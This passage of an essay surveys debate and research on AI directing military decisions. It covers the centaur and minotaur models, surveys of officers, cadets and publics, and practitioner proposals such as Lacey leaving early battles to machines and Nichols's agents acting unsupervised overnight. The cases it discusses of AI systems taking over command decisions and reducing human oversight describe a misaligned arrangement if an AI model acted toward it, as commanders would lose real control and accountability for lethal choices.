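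Scharre asked whether the minotaur was a recommendation or a warning, and Sparrow's answer had elements of both. He said that in any particular battle it will be hard not to think that the better commander should command, even if it is a machine. But he also said that the point of winning is to let people lead their own lives. He doubted that an army could try machine command and then return to human command, because generals who no longer fight wars may lose the skill. His one firm limit was that no country should start a war because software recommended it.

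### Officers at the war colleges

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them experienced enough to have worked on targeting or deployed to combat. In his experiment, described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, each officer read one of five scenarios. Four matched the types in his grid (centaur, minotaur, mosaic and singleton), and the fifth was a baseline that didn't specify the level of decision or the kind of oversight. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

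Officers liked the singleton, in which machines shape the course of a war, least. Their trust in it was 18.8% below the baseline, and their support was 18.3% below. Trust in mosaic warfare, in which people use algorithms to help with strategy, was 10.5% below the baseline. Minotaur warfare received the most support of any type, differing from the baseline by about 6.5%, but officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox".

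Supporting a technology without trusting it may not be much of a paradox, because Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected, and someone can reasonably support a technology without believing that. An officer might give a mine-clearing robot two out of five for trust because it often breaks down, and five out of five for support because losing a robot is better than losing an engineer. Officers may also support such systems because they think the enemy will use them anyway. In Lushenko's data, officers who believed that other countries' adoption compelled the United States to follow tended to trust the technology more.

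Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a form of warfare that goes against their preferences. In the podcast with his colleagues, he said that senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because their leaders describe AI as a way to stay ahead of any enemy. The survey cannot show whether officers' support is reasonable or comes from this sense of obligation. The difference would matter in practice, because an officer who has weighed a system's failures will plan for them, while one who is only following the prevailing opinion may not mention them.

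It is also not entirely clear what the officers were supporting. Lushenko's minotaur category also includes weapons that nobody supervises, so an officer who pictured a drone hunting tanks by itself might support it, yet object to software that sent her own platoon across a field. A failure would also be much more dangerous for the platoon than for the drone's owners. The result is therefore good evidence that these officers were more willing to let machines make tactical decisions than strategic ones, but weak evidence that they would accept orders from a machine.

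### What would make officers trust a system

A second experiment at the same colleges, in the same month, tested which features of a system make officers trust it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, gave each officer nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. A computer randomly varied nine features, such as the system's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians it killed. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters while the others vary. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings.

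The table gives average trust for some versions of the system, on a scale from zero to one.

| Version of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Some human control | 0.68 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Large contribution to the mission | 0.67 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
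| US regulation | 0.66 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on the officers' trust. Trust was 0.31 lower, or more than a point on the original five-point scale, when deaths were highest than when they were lowest. Full autonomy lowered trust by only 0.09 compared with a system that kept some human control. Part of this difference comes from the range Lushenko chose, since one officer mentioned scenarios with 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties. Even so, the officers do not seem to have put human control above everything else. They also trusted manually operated systems less than systems in which a person and a machine shared control.

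The officers were stricter about killing, and combining full autonomy with strikes reduced their trust by a further 0.12. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems with no person to hold accountable. Another wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Officers trusted a system less if it killed more than about 20 civilians, whatever it contributed to the mission.

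Trust did not depend on whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China, Russia or an ally also used it. This need not contradict the earlier finding about officers who feared falling behind, because that finding compared officers who held different beliefs, while this one tested whether naming a rival changes trust. Rivalry could also lead officers to support a system without making them think it works any better.

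Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. This is a stretch, because the scenarios describe an army fighting a large war with a new technology, and in his 2024 article he describes the same experiment as being about trust "on the battlefield". He argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level, and he invites anyone who disagrees to repeat the experiment with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. His other experiment gives some reason to disagree, because officers in it reacted differently to tactical and strategic uses.

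The closest British comparison is a 2025 study of senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, by Marina Miron and colleagues. According to Lushenko, those officers judged tactical, operational and strategic uses of AI by much the same factors as the Americans did. This suggests the results are not limited to the United States, although both groups were senior officers in allied Western forces.

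### Cadets

Senior officers often assume that younger ones, who grew up with computers, will trust AI more. Lushenko tested this in November 2023 by giving his conjoint experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially those that contributed the most to the mission.

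The second result is more worrying. A less accurate system misidentifies more targets, so these cadets seemed more willing to accept mistakes in exchange for success. Age is one possible reason, and experience is another. The war college officers had seen the consequences of mistakes, and the cadets may become more cautious once they have commanded soldiers.

In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Sparrow question the assumption that cadets will simply trust AI. Lushenko cites the paper as evidence that military people distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and do not want to hand decisions over to machines completely. In the podcast with his colleagues, he added that cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. He concluded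 that cadets may be "digital immigrants" as much as digital natives. If their trust depends on training, armies have considerable influence over whether future officers accept machine direction, and a duty not to train them to trust bad software.

The most detailed evidence on cadets comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take part, and 236 finished. They compared these cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and taken part in Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 nine-country experiment. The table shows net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

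| Statement | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial uses | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is more accurate than people | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets liked AI more than the public did but had less faith in its accuracy. Consistent with this, in the experiment's aircraft task they changed their answers after advice little more than half as often as the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer if the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", but whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference.

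Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have made the cadets better at judging when to trust AI, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, about what one would expect from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and in that time language models made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. To test the effect of education, researchers would have to compare cadets before and after the training, or compare people who are equally good at recognising aircraft.

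Australian research has produced broadly similar findings. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt have studied the views of future officers there, and surveys of Australian cadets found them open to working alongside autonomous systems under the right conditions. Lushenko objects that the Australian studies describe attitudes without testing what causes them, and that they do not specifically measure trust. But the studies also covered whether cadets would rather oversee a robot or carry out a mission themselves, which his own experiments leave out and which relates more closely to what a soldier's job will be.

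### What these early surveys can still show

The war college officers answered before the Pentagon had a chatbot for the whole department, and more than two years before Maven helped to select thousands of targets in Iran. Their average scores are therefore a poor guide to how much officers trust AI in late 2026. Trust could have risen or fallen since then. Lushenko cites research in which people start with high trust in AI and lose it as they see the AI make errors, but an officer who uses a good planning tool every day could just as easily come to rely on it.

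Comparisons within a survey should last longer. An officer who rates a system lower for killing civilians is expressing a value as well as a guess about the technology, and there is no obvious reason for that value to change with the next model. The preference for some human control is less certain to last, because it might rest on a belief that machines make more mistakes, in which case it should weaken as machines improve. The surveys also provide a baseline, so researchers could repeat the October 2023 experiments at the same colleges to find out whether the war in Iran changed officers' minds.

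These responses cannot show what officers would do in combat. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey does not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Holbrook's participants often deferred to a robot whose advice was random, so an officer who writes that she will never fully trust AI may still accept a target it recommends when she is tired and under stress.

Growing acceptance would not prove that the acceptance was wise. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow said that when a generation stops worrying about a technology, it may have learned that the old fears were silly, or the fears may have been right and people no longer notice what they have lost.

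### The argument among practitioners in 2026

By 2026 military writers were discussing systems that already existed. The introduction to Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) said that AI and autonomous systems "are not future concepts". Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, began with software that had built courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base the year before. Most of these writers accept that AI will do much of a staff's work, but they disagree about what should be left to the commander.

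The most radical is James Lacey, whose essay in Small Wars Journal would leave the decisive early battles to machines.

Nichols wants officers to stay in command, with AI agents under them. An agent is a language model that uses tools and a memory to carry out a task in many steps. Nichols objects to the Pentagon's slogan that staff should "use" AI, because he sees agents as subordinates to command rather than tools to use. He would organise agents into units under human commanders, qualify them for particular missions, run them on models that the unit controls, and make the commander responsible for everything the agents do.

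His main evidence is a hobby project in a Maryland basement, where six graphics cards and a stack of small computers run dozens of agents that look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before scalpers can. The agents work day and night, following his intent even when they can't reach him. He says he learned to give them intent by first failing at it.

If Nichols makes a bad purchase, he loses some money and can see afterwards what he paid, but a commander may never learn whether a different attack would have saved more soldiers. The hobby shows that one person can direct many agents by intent on a narrow task with clear results, but it is little evidence that this would work in a battle where the enemy is trying to mislead them.

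Nichols recognises that agents' abilities are uneven. He cites results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours. The same model failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Commanders usually infer small abilities from large ones, because an officer who can plan a 30-hour operation can almost certainly read a clock, but they can't make that inference about agents. Nichols therefore proposes certifying agents task by task. This is sensible, but battles tend to produce tasks that nobody anticipated.

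Nichols's model also leaves open whether agents may direct people. He mentions a British officer who suggested in 2020 that an army could promote a robot to corporal and put soldiers under its command. Those soldiers would be in a minotaur, a team in which a machine directs people, even if a human commanded the corporal. Nichols says the commander must own the risk. But a commander who is asleep while dozens of agents work has formal authority over their decisions and little actual control over them until morning.

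Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear that commanders will lose the judgement that both of these plans rely on. They borrow the idea of *coup d'œil* from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, meaning a trained commander's ability to grasp a whole situation at a glance. They think practice builds this ability and experience sustains it, and that an officer who mostly approves a machine's plans gets less of both. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture". If every headquarters uses the same model, they may all overlook the same ambush, whereas a mixture of human staffs might include an officer who suspects it.

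This is a serious objection to Lacey, whose last human order has to anticipate a whole campaign, and to Nichols, whose officers have to recognise when an agent has misunderstood them. Neither can count on commanders to state their intent well if they have never had to fight a battle themselves. But Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's case depends on an assumption about how judgement develops. Officers in peacetime already get very little practice at war, and software could give them hundreds of simulated battles against a capable opponent. Whether AI weakens judgement probably depends on whether officers make their own plan before they see the machine's.

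Some writers want to deal with the problem through education. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) recommends teaching officers how agents work and how to build them, and using classrooms to experiment with them. It also recommends using agents in war games and running stress tests to find out whether a staff that depends on them would survive an attack on its networks. An article in Military Strategy Magazine, by contrast, questions whether language models are suitable for planning whole campaigns, and whether a staff run only by such models would be acceptable where war is an art and not a science. The article therefore calls it premature to predict that commanders will become the agents of AI systems, carrying out valid strategies they can't understand.

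### Chinese views

Chinese officers have considered machine command for at least as long. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, found the phrase "battlefield singularity" in Chinese military writing and made it known in English through a 2017 report. Like Thomas Adams in the United States, Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college had argued that people would eventually have to leave most decisions in battle to machines.

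In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" for computer war games. It acted as the supreme commander in large simulated operations, a role few senior officers were available to play. The researchers designed it to imitate an experienced human commander and limited its memory so that it would forget things as a person does. The army confined it to the laboratory.

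The report shows that Chinese researchers are studying machine command, but not that China plans to adopt it. Software that stands in for a busy general is useful for training whether or not anyone would obey it in a war. China also has a political reason to keep people in top command. The Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, and a machine that made its own decisions could threaten that control as much as a disloyal general could. The Party could still accept software that directs soldiers at lower levels, and might even prefer it to officers it distrusts if it thought the software would be more obedient.

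American writers who cite China as a reason to hurry should therefore distinguish between these levels. Fear of a Chinese AI general is a weak reason to build an American one, but faster Chinese software for assigning targets could put real pressure on American staffs.

### The minotaur in scholarship

Few scholars have replied directly to Sparrow and Henschke. The conversation with Scharre is the fullest response to their forecast. Most later writers have adopted the minotaur image without disputing the premises, such as the claim that robots will long remain worse than people at physical work. Lushenko turned the image into a category for surveys, and William Barry and Blair Wilcox use "minotaur drift" to name a danger.

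James Johnson's book *The AI Commander: Centaur Teaming, Command, and Ethical Dilemmas* (2024) discusses many of the same problems and examines how working closely with machines affects the moral judgement of the people who are supposed to be in charge. It is more a study of how centaurs can go wrong than a reply to the prediction that minotaurs will replace them.

The image also appears in writing on management. In *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, Jadad (2026) places decisions on a scale with five positions: pure human, centaur, co-equal, minotaur and pure AI. A decision's position depends on who frames the problem, who can redirect the work and who answers for the result. In one example of a minotaur, hospital software decides the order in which patients are seen, and clinicians have limited power to override it.

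Jadad uses "minotaur" in a wider sense than Sparrow and Henschke, whose minotaur has a human body because machines lack hands and legs. In Jadad's version, people mostly supervise, deal with exceptions and sign things. A committee that approves whatever its investment software suggests is therefore a minotaur for Jadad, even though its members do no physical work. The wider meaning fits a headquarters staff that follows a planning program. It is less useful for a gun crew, whose members do the physical work and have no override.

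Jadad usefully describes how one arrangement turns into another. A decision can begin with a person framing the problem and end in a process led by software, while the committees and signatures stay the same. Jadad applies the scale to one decision or task at a time, which avoids labelling a whole organisation. He gives no data on how often such changes happen, and he acknowledges that the five positions on the scale may make no consistent difference to performance.

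### Recruits

Sparrow's worry that nobody would enlist to be "fodder for the machines" was about military effectiveness as well as ethics, since an army that puts off recruits will be short of soldiers. He gave the example of a submarine on which a computer makes all the combat decisions while one or two people grease the engines and load torpedoes. He thought their job would be "a really miserable role".

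He is probably right about the submarine, but machine direction may deter future lieutenants much more than future privates. A private already spends most of the day following orders, and might care more about pay, friends and the chance of surviving than about who planned the patrol. A young officer joins expecting to lead, so software that made her decisions would take away much of what attracted her. Some recruits might even prefer software-directed units if those units lost fewer soldiers.

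The surveys do not help much here because Lushenko, Kahn, Miron and the researchers in Australia all asked officers or people training to become officers. The centaur model gives them a flattering role, and they have the most authority to lose. Separate surveys are needed of privates and corporals, who would do most of the carrying and loading in a minotaur team, and of people who have not yet decided whether to enlist, the group Sparrow is worried about.

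### Civilians

Henschke is more concerned about civilians. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, he imagined an invading force whose strategic decisions are known or believed to come from AI. He expected the local population to distrust it deeply even if it obeyed the laws of war and had come on a humanitarian mission. People who distrust a force are less likely to cooperate with it, so the force could fail without having done anything unlawful. He allowed that the distrust might fade as people become used to AI.

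Sparrow thought the effect could go either way. Software that kills fewer bystanders could win people over, but he also imagined a soldier at a checkpoint who, when asked why he is there, answers that a computer told him to be. He added that a computer can't feel regret, stand trial for war crimes or explain to a family why their son has come home in a body bag.

The checkpoint example suggests that people may object to having no one to appeal to as much as they object to the computer. If a woman needs to get her father to a hospital and the program has closed the road, she may not care who chose the checkpoint's location as long as the sergeant can let her through. If he can only say that the system doesn't allow it, she has good reason to distrust the force, just as she would if a distant general had given the order. An army could reduce the problem by giving soldiers who deal with civilians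 real power to make exceptions.

Nobody has tested Henschke's prediction on an occupied population. The best available evidence is about what people in mostly peaceful countries think of military AI. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Participants rated six uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

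The autonomous defence system received the lowest average rating in every country, but only Britain's average, 3.89, was below the scale's midpoint of four. Support depended most on whether people thought AI was good for society in general. With the other factors held constant, each extra point on that measure was associated with 0.45 more points of support. Believing that machines should never make decisions about life and death made almost no difference to support for the six uses together, but it lowered support for the autonomous system.

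This gives Henschke some reason to worry less about an army's own citizens. If their views of military AI follow their views of AI in daily life, a government may be able to direct its troops with software without much public protest, at least until something goes wrong. It could also lose support for reasons unrelated to war, such as layoffs that people blame on AI.

But Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about software that gives orders to soldiers. The survey's nearest item was AI that recommends safe evacuation routes during combat, which most people would see as help. They also left out countries at war, such as Ukraine and Israel, and asked about military AI in general rather than its use by a foreign army in the respondent's own town. People may well fear an invader's use of a technology they approve of for their own side. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who trusted Russia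 less supported military AI more, presumably because they imagined it defending them.

People can also see an action as legitimate without approving of it. In the podcast, Lushenko described a survey open to all US Army chaplains about drone strikes under looser or stricter rules, inside and outside declared war zones. The chaplains' views on whether a strike was legal sometimes differed widely from their views on whether it was moral, and some considered a strike legitimate but were less willing to support it. Similarly, a population could accept that a machine-directed force had followed every rule and still want it to leave.
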